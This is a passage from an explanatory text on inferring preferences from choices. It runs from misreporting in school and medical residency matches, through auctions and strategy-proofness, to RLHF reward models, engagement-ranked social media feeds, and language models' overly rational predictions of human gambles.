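The weakest applicants were the most likely to misreport their preferences. Those whom no programme would rank were more than twice as likely to do so as the rest. In a follow-up survey, high scorers on the entrance exam were less likely to have misreported than average scorers. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), also links misreporting to weaker applicants.

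These figures cover only one kind of lie. In the survey, 59 of 292 applicants said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they wanted, and only 18 of those 59 had misreported about a scholarship. Surveys probably miss many misreports as well, because only 29 of the 53 respondents whose lists contained a scholarship misreport admitted it. Researchers have since applied the scholarship test to university admissions in Hungary and the Australian state of Victoria. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) reports that, across the three systems, 17 to 35 per cent of the lists that could reveal this kind of misreport contained one.

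### American medical students

In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (2018), Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their lists to the national match. The students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, which paid gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. A computer then assigned places by deferred acceptance, using simulated rivals and a random test score for each student. Rees-Jones and Skowronek told the students that this was the same procedure as in the real match and linked to the official training materials. Every student had some chance at every programme, so a false list always lowered a student's expected payment.

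Even so, 23 per cent of the students submitted a list that was out of order, incomplete or both. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others, though part of the gap arose because students with low scores misreported more. Of the students who said they had misreported in the real match, 33 per cent also did so in the experiment, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the task partly reflected how students had behaved in the real match a few days earlier, when their careers were at stake.

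Surveys of medical students also suggest misreporting, though less reliably. In an earlier survey by Rees-Jones, 17 per cent of 579 students in the match said their list did not show their true preferences, but only 5 per cent of all respondents gave a strategic reason. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, asked third-year students at one medical school what would influence their future lists. Of the 140 who replied, 63 per cent said that how competitive they thought they were would matter at least moderately. Some of them may have been thinking about which programmes to apply to rather than how to rank them.

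### Why people misreport

The simplest explanation is that people mistake deferred acceptance for a procedure in which lying helps. Many school districts have used *immediate acceptance*, also called the Boston mechanism, in which every acceptance is final. In the example, North would take Ben in the first round and South would take Carla. Ana would apply to South in the second round, find it full, and end up at West. If she had put South first, South would have taken her instead of Carla. Job offers and ordinary college applications often work a little like this, so people have good reason to learn not to waste their first choice.

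The reasons people give fit this explanation. Israeli applicants who admitted misreporting their preferences about a scholarship mostly said their chances were slim or they wanted to improve their odds of admission. In an earlier survey, 18 per cent of applicants said there was an advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, although the question included a reminder that the organisers had made clear there was none. Most of these applicants could not explain what the advantage was.

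Even people who rank honestly may not understand why they should. In an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg, 68 per cent of people ranked schools honestly under ordinary deferred acceptance, where that is the best strategy. When the best strategy was instead to list the schools in reverse order, only 16 per cent found it. Many of the people who ranked honestly in other studies may simply have listed their options in the order they liked them.

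Experiments can show that pessimism is also a cause of misreporting. Shengwu Li gave each person a random priority score between 1 and 10, then had them rank four small cash prizes. A computer went through the lists from the highest score to the lowest and gave each person the remaining prize they had ranked highest. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with a score of 1 as with a score of 10. In Hungary, after the government cut scholarships in some fields, misreports involving the affected programmes more than quadrupled.

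A person who has no chance of a place loses nothing by leaving it off the list, and if ranking takes any effort, leaving it off is sensible. This could explain why many Israeli applicants left out the funded place, but not why it appeared below the unfunded one on 73 lists, since the right order would have taken no more effort.

Some economists think these applicants know what they are doing. *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness* (Meisner 2021) models people who enjoy getting the place they ranked first and dislike being turned down. Suppose an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of getting a favourite place worth 10 units of utility, and is certain of getting another place worth 8. An honest list is worth 8.1 on average, and a list with the certain place on top is worth 8. If getting the place ranked first adds a bonus of 1, the honest list rises to 8.15 and the false one to 9.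 Any bonus above about 0.11 makes lying worthwhile.

Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin rely on loss aversion instead. In their account, people compare what they get with what they expected, and someone who ranks a long shot first starts to hope for it and then feels its loss. If these comparisons matter to the same applicant as much as the places themselves, the applicant does better to leave the favourite off when losses weigh more than about 2.05 times as much as gains. If the favourite were a 50 per cent chance, losses would have to weigh more than 3 times as much, so the applicant would give up on long shots first, as people do in the data. The two theories differ when the applicant has no chance of getting the favourite. The order of the list then has no effect on the odds, so loss aversion gives no reason to lie, while Meisner's applicant would still lie to avoid the rejection.

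If either theory is right, honesty was never the best strategy for these people, and their lists are not mistakes. The evidence is mixed. An experiment by Andrew Kloosterman and Peter Troyan supports the idea that people dislike rejection. But when Rees-Jones and Skowronek reminded half of their students of where they expected to match, the reminder did not change how often they misreported. In Li's experiment the prizes were worth at most $1.25, and it seems unlikely that so many people were protecting themselves from disappointment over so little money.

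Distrust matters in some places but hardly at all in others. Parents in Denver and New Orleans told interviewers that they listed only one or two schools because a longer list might be treated as permission to give them an unpopular one. But 97 per cent of the American medical students trusted the organisers to run the match honestly, and very few of the Israeli applicants who misreported blamed distrust.

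### Misreports that cost nothing

Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and YingHua He have argued that most of these lies are harmless, because the applicant would not have got the place anyway. In the example, Ben gets West whether he lies by putting it first or submits an honest list. His lie also helps Ana and Carla, who then get their first choices.

Hassidim and colleagues estimated how many misreports lost the applicant a scholarship by correcting 130 false lists and running the match again. Moving each funded place to just above its unfunded version gave 3 applicants a scholarship they had missed, and moving it to the top of the list gave 10 applicants one. The true number is probably closer to 3, because honest applicants usually ranked the two versions close together. Rees-Jones and Shorrer give the equivalent ranges from the published studies.

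| | Misreports that cost the applicant a scholarship |
|---|---|
| Israel, psychology | 2–8% |
| Victoria, Australia | 1–20% |
| Hungary | 12–19% |

Artemov and his colleagues are right that most of these misreports did no damage. But those that did cost applicants an average of more than $5,000 in Israel and more than $3,000 in Hungary. Applicants could not have known in advance whether misreporting would hurt them, and some were too pessimistic about their chances. In one study in Mexico City, 22 per cent of students did not put their favourite school first, and 23 per cent of those would have got in if they had. These figures are rough, because the researchers inferred each student's favourite school from the university the student hoped to attend later.

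Even lies that don't hurt the students who tell them mislead an economist who treats their lists as their true preferences. A student who leaves out a famous school because it is out of reach appears not to want to go there. A forecast of demand for places if the school expanded would then be too low, much as the forecasts for BART went wrong when the model incorrectly represented what commuters disliked.

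*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reviews several ways to recover students' true preferences from the lists they submit, which it calls a central challenge for the field. One method assumes only that the final match is stable. Suppose a student gets into school C, could also have got into D and E, and had no chance at A or B. The economist concludes that the student prefers C to D and E, but concludes nothing about A and B, wherever they appear on the list.

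This method works well when the market is large and few applicants lose a better place by lying. It would fail in the three-person example. After Ben lies, North takes Ana, whom it ranks below him, so North appears to have been open to him and the economist wrongly concludes that he prefers West. This problem mostly goes away with thousands of applicants, because one person's list hardly changes who gets in where. Lies that lose applicants a better place remain a problem in a market of any size, because the method assumes that these applicants prefer the place they got to the one they could have had.

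### Auctions and obvious honesty

Economists had met a similar puzzle in auctions. In a sealed second-price auction, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $50 should bid $50. Raising the bid to $60 makes a difference only if the best rival bid falls between $50 and $60, and then the bidder wins and pays too much. In laboratory experiments that John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin published in 1987, people kept bidding more than the object was worth to them.

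The same people did much better in an auction where the price rises on a clock and bidders drop out until only one is left. The best strategy is effectively the same, to stay in until the price reaches $50 and then leave, and bidders soon learned it. Standard theory treats the two auctions as equivalent, so it can't explain why one is so much easier.

In 2017, Li offered an explanation based on whether honesty is obviously the best strategy. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible result from the first point where the two differ is at least as good as the other's best possible result from that point. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

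In the rising auction, a bidder who values the item at $50 gains nothing by leaving at $40, and the worst outcome of staying until $50 is also to gain nothing. Once the price reaches $50, staying longer can't gain anything. The bidder can see this at each point without thinking about the other bidders. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of $50 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $60 might win at a price of $1 and gain $49. To see that the $60 bid is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each amount that the rivals might offer.

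Li's priority experiment also had a version in which people took turns instead of submitting lists. The person with the highest score picked a prize, then the next person picked from what was left. Taking the best remaining prize is obviously dominant, because the person gets it immediately. People made fewer mistakes when they took turns than when they submitted lists, 29 per cent of which were out of order.

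Taking turns works because everyone is in a single queue. With deferred acceptance, each programme may have its own queue. As a result, Ana may end up at South if she submits an honest list, while a false list that puts West above South might get her North. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant when applicants submit complete lists.

Asking questions one at a time helps a little. South ranks Ana first, so the organisers can ask her whether South is her first choice and give it to her if she says yes. They can do the same with Ben for West and Carla for North. In the example all three say no, and any further question can make lying look useful. Suppose the organisers ask Ana to name her first choice. If she truthfully says North, she may lose it to Ben and end up at South. If she says West and ranks North second, she might lose West to Ben and get North. Whenever that happens, an honest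 answer would have got her North too, but she can see this only by working through the cases.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski means that no procedure that guarantees a stable match can be obviously strategy-proof in general. A school district that wants stability therefore has to rely on applicants to work out that honesty is best, or to believe the people who tell them so.

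### Clearer explanations and taking turns

Most attempts at improvement have kept deferred acceptance and changed the explanation. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions, then had them rank prizes in ten rounds for real money. Two descriptions covered the whole procedure, either round by round or by working out a menu of options as in Ana's case. Two others covered only the fact that the procedure was strategy-proof. In one of these, the short menu description, participants read that other people's lists determine a person's menu and that the person gets their highest-ranked option from it.

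| Description | Score on questions about strategy-proofness | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Full procedure, round by round | 56% | 56% |
| Full procedure, with the menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the procedure works did not help people see that honesty was best. Three-quarters of those who learned the round-by-round version worked out a result without a mistake on their first try, but they scored about the same on strategy-proofness as people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description taught strategy-proofness best, but about four in ten rankings were still dishonest.

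People who scored above roughly 75 to 80 per cent on the questions generally ranked honestly in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds. Those below that level did so about half the time, whether their scores were low or middling, so partial understanding seems to help little. People with high scores may also have been more careful in general, so an explanation that raised everyone's score might not raise honesty by as much.

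Advising people to rank honestly can work better than explaining the procedure. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019), people ranked more honestly under deferred acceptance when told the best strategy, whether or not the procedure was also explained. In a classroom experiment with another strategy-proof procedure, advice to be honest helped, but describing the procedure made students less honest, even when they also received the advice. Among the American medical students, those who had taken advice from the match's official website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

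Hermstrüwer also found that the Boston mechanism improved people's sense of fairness, which designers had not expected. They had promoted deferred acceptance partly because it protects families who don't know how to strategize.

Where every school ranks students in the same order, designers can let students take turns choosing, but this may not fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* summarises an experiment by Meisner, Süer, Tolksdorf and Tominaj in which a test score determined each student's place in the queue. Some students took a hard test, which made them underestimate their position, and others took an easy one, which made them overestimate it. Among students who did not learn their rank, those who took the hard test more often lost a school they wanted to someone with a lower score.

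Telling top scorers their rank reduced the problem in the underconfident group. In the overconfident group, learning their rank hurt lower scorers, who often responded to the bad news by misreporting more. The experimenters also had students choose in turn while seeing which places remained, which made the best strategy obvious in Li's sense. Fewer students missed a place they should have had than when they knew only their rank, but some still did.

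## AI systems that infer what people want from what they choose

An economist who takes families' dishonest school rankings at face value misjudges what those families want. AI developers face a similar risk because they train many systems on people's choices, using the logit rule to infer preferences from them. If a reward model misrepresents people's preferences, developers end up training an AI system to pursue something those people don't want, whereas an error in McFadden's model of commuters would have led to a bad forecast.

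### From choices to scores

A language model trained only to imitate internet text will imitate the bad along with the good. Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they estimate one from people's choices between answers, a process called *reward learning*. Reward learning followed by training the model with that estimate is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps.

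1. People see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It gives any answer a numerical score.
3. Developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The second step relies on the logit rule. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B as

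P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and β is the *rationality parameter*, which is unrelated to the β in the formulas for inequality aversion and present bias. If β is 0, people choose at random. If the scores differ by 1, people pick the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The choices alone don't determine β, because the formula always multiplies it by the gap between the scores. A β of 1 with a gap of 2 predicts the same choices as a β of 2 with a gap of 1. Developers therefore usually fix β at a single value for everyone.

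### Errors that all point the same way

The formula allows for mistakes but treats them as random. If all the raters prefer accurate answers but click the wrong button a fifth of the time, the accurate answer still wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and gets the higher score, so the mistakes do little harm.

If the raters are also in a hurry and take length as a sign of effort, the reward model, with β fixed at 1, would learn these gaps.

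| Comparison | Raters' choices | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer against one with a mistake, same length | 80% pick the accurate one | 1.39 |
| Long answer against a short one, equally accurate | 90% pick the long one | 2.20 |

If the gaps add up, a long answer with a mistake scores 0.81 more than a short accurate one. Training then pushes a chatbot that could give either answer towards the one with the mistake, even though every rater cares about accuracy and none wants padding.

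Hiring more raters would make the estimate of 2.20 more precise but wouldn't correct its error. Changing β doesn't help either, because a β of 2 halves both gaps and length still outweighs accuracy. Some people do want longer answers, and their choices would look exactly the same.

### Three answers that are nearly alike

Using the logit rule also means assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which led the rule to predict that drivers would switch to a bus because of its paint. Xu and colleagues tested whether this assumption matters for reward models. They used answers from two OpenAI models of the time to one question, whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer with a bare no, while GPT-4 added a little about who Oppenheimer was. They used GPT-4 to simulate human raters, instructing it to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the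 time and an informative one 70 per cent. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 per cent of cases.

Xu and colleagues first trained the reward model on questions that each had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. It predicted about 70 per cent of new choices correctly, roughly the best possible with raters who disagree this much. They then trained it on questions with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. Its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50 per cent, worse than guessing, because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

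The 30 per cent of raters who want a concise answer all pick the GPT-3.5 one. The other 70 per cent split among three GPT-4 answers they like about equally, so each gets about 23 per cent. The logit rule reproduces those shares only if the GPT-3.5 answer scores about 0.25 higher than each of the others. With three near-copies on the list, the reward model would rank GPT-4 first only if more than 75 per cent of raters preferred it.

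This test used a single question and simulated raters, though Xu and colleagues report similar results for other questions. They also say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common form of RLHF, because people compare only two answers at a time, so a third can't split their votes.

Some other training methods can favour the less popular idea even when people compare only two answers at a time. They score each answer by the language model's probability of writing it, without a separate reward model. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea with 10 equally good phrasings, and 40 per cent prefer an idea with 100. To match people's choices, each phrasing of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. The popular idea's phrasings then have a total weight of 15, against 100 for the other's, so the language model expresses the popular idea only 13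 per cent of the time. Long answers can usually be reworded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

For longer lists of answers, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In their example, the method is flawed if the chosen answer simply counts as beating each of the others. Over 100 questions, each of the 30 choices of GPT-3.5 counts as three wins over GPT-4, while each of the 70 choices of GPT-4 counts as one win over GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 wins 90 to 70 despite being chosen less often. Asking raters to rank all four answers would work better. Seventy of the rankings would put all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, and GPT-4 would win 210 to 90.

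*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) turns the complaint into a formal requirement. Adding a copy of an existing answer should not change the learned scores, as long as the data correctly reflect how often people prefer each answer to each of the others.

### One score for people who disagree

Extra options can still cause problems when people compare answers in pairs. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue gets the higher score. When green is added, the two who prefer red rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If each person compares every pair once, red now wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, so red gets the higher score even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

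If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. The fitted reward model ranks options by how often they win, so red now comes first. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule from voting theory under which a group's ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Red is not an absurd winner, since nobody ranks it last, but a chatbot's choice between red and blue should not depend on whether the survey included green.

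Sometimes no set of scores can fit people's choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a case with three answers, where two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even when each rater is consistent, for example if one ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. To match the first two majorities, a reward model must score A about 0.69 above B, and B about 0.69 above C. That puts A about 1.39 above C, although most people prefer C. The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

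Adding detail to a reward model doesn't always improve it. A crude model might be unable to tell A from C, which hides the cycle but also loses real differences between answers. More detail preserves those differences but exposes more cycles. Dong and colleagues tested artificial data and three sets of real preferences, and found that the total error was often lowest at a moderate level of detail.

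Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the rule always picks it, so blue wins with or without green. If the majorities form a balanced cycle, the rule picks at random. That treats the raters more fairly, though a user might be surprised that an assistant's answer to a contested question was chosen at random.

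### Behaviour with more than one explanation

These proposals combine people's choices in better ways, but they still treat each choice as evidence of what the person wants, even though the choice in the length example was evidence of haste. One might hope that with enough data a system could work out both what people want and what mistakes they make when choosing.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that data alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. The paper splits a person into a set of preferences and a *planner*, the process that turns those preferences into actions. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. The following four accounts all fit a diner who orders dessert every evening.

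| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| Dessert | Picks what they want |
| To avoid dessert | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Orders dessert whatever they want |
| To eat less sugar | Means to refuse, but gives in when the trolley arrives |

All four fit every dinner equally well. More observation won't distinguish them, because the theorem holds even if we know what the diner would do in every possible situation. The same problem arose with the impatient smoker and the present-biased smoker, but here it covers every possible mistake.

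Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do when several fit, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Anyone who has a program for the diner's behaviour can turn it into one of the first three explanations with a few extra lines. The fourth is probably longer because it needs details of when the diner gives in and how strongly, although Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this without proving it. Preferring simplicity also doesn't rule out that a person wants exactly the opposite and always fails to get it, since reversing both their wants and their way of choosing takes hardly any code.

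Nobody believes in the mirror image, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the result makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. With a few such assumptions, a system might be able to learn the rest.

A poker example shows how small an assumption may be enough to infer what someone wants from what they choose. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. If we assume that Alice gets what she wants when she can see everyone's cards, watching her play one hand face up would show which explanation is right.

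Other cases are harder because people don't share the assumption that would settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann point to Slovic and Tversky's subjects, who disagreed about Allais's gambles and sometimes changed their minds. A system that had to decide whether the Allais pattern is a preference or a mistake would get different instructions from different people, and sometimes from the same person at different times.

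### Models of how people go wrong

Researchers have tried several kinds of outside assumption. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues, having found that the logit rule goes wrong when somebody repeats the same mistake, assumed particular biases and estimated people's preferences together with their short-sightedness and present bias. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues started from something close to the logit rule and let the data adjust it. According to Horter and colleagues, work of this kind often finds that building in known biases helps. Lawrence Chan and two colleagues reported in 2021 that a good model of people's irrationality can produce better estimates than assuming that people are rational.

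Horter and colleagues keep the logit rule but let β vary from one choice to the next. For each comparison, a second AI model estimates the chance that the rater showed a known bias, such as continuing with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. When that chance is high, β falls towards 0 and the choice counts for less.

To test this, they simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four on about 29,000 questions designed to reveal biases. A language model trained in the usual way, with a fixed β, gave the unbiased answer less than 2 per cent of the time, and other fixed values did no better. With a varying β, it gave the unbiased answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before training.

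The improvement depended on the second model detecting the bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did little better than chance, the share hardly changed. Lowering β also shrinks the influence of a biased choice without removing it, so a common bias needs a large reduction. In the length example, nine raters chose the longer answer for every one who chose the shorter. Each choice of the longer answer would have to count for less than a ninth as much as a choice of the shorter one before the reward model stopped favouring length.

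Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting an AI model decide which choices reflect what people really want. They reply that they discount choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people are less rational. This is a good defence for probability puzzles, which have a right answer, but it would be much weaker for loss aversion or Allais's gambles, where economists still disagree about what counts as a mistake after decades of experiments.

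People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A system that treats the early choices as informed will recommend too many films of the other kinds.

How much the system can learn about a viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose the system can assume only that the viewer's choices become, on average, almost as good as always picking the best kind of film. It can then find the viewer's favourite kind quite easily by guessing the one they watched last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of recovering the rest of the viewer's preferences. Once a viewer watches only thrillers, their choices give no further evidence about whether they prefer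 comedies or documentaries.

The system can learn more if the viewer keeps choosing by the logit rule after learning what they like. The viewer will then go on watching some of everything, and the proportions reveal how much they like each kind. This extra information comes from the assumption that people's lapses follow the logit formula, the same assumption that failed for the hurried raters.

### What a feed learns from engagement

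Social media companies have the most experience of inferring what people want from what they do. Their systems choose which posts to show each user, mostly by predicting *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies and time spent looking. A typical feed multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. This method applies revealed preference to every post, and it goes wrong if people engage with things they would rather not see.

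*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

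The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
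| User feels better about the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Overall, users slightly preferred what the algorithm picked, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But they would have been better off, by their own account, with no algorithm for political tweets. The effects on what users wanted were small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm favoured ones that conflicted with users'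 values, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was clearly negative for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans, and it was slightly positive for Republicans when the researchers repeated the study.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 7 per cent of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, the main problem is treating an argument as a request for similar posts, rather than using engagement at all. But the evidence on replies is thin, because it comes from fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and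 nobody has yet tested the explanation with an experiment.

### The case for clicks

People use feeds ranked by engagement more than chronological ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what specialists from seven large platforms and several universities agreed on at a workshop. Users whom researchers gave a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020 spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Several platforms have kept some users on such feeds for months or years, and these users also came back less often. It seems unlikely that all the extra use of engagement-ranked feeds is a mistake on users' part.

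Short-run engagement can be a poor guide to whether people will keep coming back. Facebook turned off many of its quality checks, such as its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month they were slightly more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. In 2012, YouTube began to count viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run.

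Asking people what they want also has problems, as it did with the free cholesterol test for blood donors. People may give the answer that sounds best, or have no clear idea of what they will enjoy. Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets they had collected by what users said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so they could not tell whether users would have welcomed politer tweets from their opponents.

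Platforms also have far less survey data than click data. A platform can record every click, but it can ask users about only a tiny fraction of posts and has to predict the other answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which means they explained about 4 per cent of the variation. A feed based only on such predictions would often be wrong about what users would say, even if users were always right about what they wanted.

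Most platforms at the workshop therefore used both kinds of evidence, and five of the seven were already predicting survey answers. They still have to decide how much weight to give each signal, and they can't work that out from the signals alone. In 2021 Facebook stopped treating a user's likelihood of commenting on or sharing a political post as a reason to promote it. In effect, it assumed that joining an argument about politics is poor evidence of wanting another one. Armstrong and Mindermann say outside assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

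## Language models that predict what people will do

Reward learning infers what people want from their choices. Researchers and companies also use language models to forecast what people will choose, often as a cheap substitute for surveys and experiments.

Choosing well, imitating people and predicting a particular person are different tasks that are easily confused. A $2 lottery ticket that pays back $1 on average shows the difference. A model choosing for itself, with only money at stake, should turn the ticket down. A model imitating people should buy it about as often as they do. If a neighbour buys a ticket every Friday, a model should predict that they will buy one this Friday. Training a model to calculate what gambles are worth helps it choose well, but makes its predictions worse if it starts to predict that everyone else will make the same calculation.

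### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 9,831 problems from the public dataset choices13k. Each problem is a choice between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, and at least 15 people had answered each one. The researchers asked the models what one participant would choose, what share of participants would choose each gamble, and what the model would choose in a participant's place. In some runs the models answered immediately, and in others they reasoned step by step first.

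The table shows the results for predicting one participant after reasoning. Expected value is the average payout, and a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
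| People | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed expected value almost perfectly, though the choices themselves followed it only loosely. When GPT-4o chose in a participant's place, its choices still had a 0.90 correlation with expected value. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do, its answers were closer to people's actual choices.

These figures make the models look slightly worse than they were. If 60 per cent of people take the gamble with the higher average payout, the best guess about any one of them is that they will take it, and a model that guesses this way every time will look more rational than people are as a group. This problem doesn't arise when models are asked what share of people will take each gamble, yet their answers to that question followed expected value only slightly less closely. GPT-4o had also learned something about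 how people gamble, since its predictions matched their choices better than expected value alone did (0.61 against 0.48).

Reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, but it increased the average squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. After reasoning, a model gave the same answer each time, which amounted to predicting that everyone would make the same choice. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied more, but in some problems it seemed to ignore the odds altogether.

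Liu and colleagues then tested what the models would infer from other people's choices, using 47 examples from an earlier psychology experiment. For example, someone who chooses a red candy over a blue and a green one together probably likes red more than someone who chooses it over just a blue one. GPT-4o ranked the examples almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes the chooser is rational. When electric shocks replaced the candies, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

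People interpret each other's choices as rational even though those choices often aren't, and GPT-4o made the same mistake. This makes its errors hard to spot. A manager may be convinced by an overly rational forecast of what customers will do, because the manager would have made the same forecast.

### What newer models do

All five of those models are now out of date, and later ones mostly follow expected value more closely when they choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. No leading model of either kind had a correlation with people above 0.42. Ge and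 colleagues picked gambles that bring out human departures from expected value, so 0.14 is probably unusually low. Their comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found similar results. GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when it paid more on average than the sure option, and 3 per cent of the time when it paid less. When the two paid the same on average, it took the gamble only 28 per cent of the time, so it was not indifferent to risk. GPT-4o mini, an older model, took 83 per cent of the better gambles and 54 per cent of the worse ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told to do something else.

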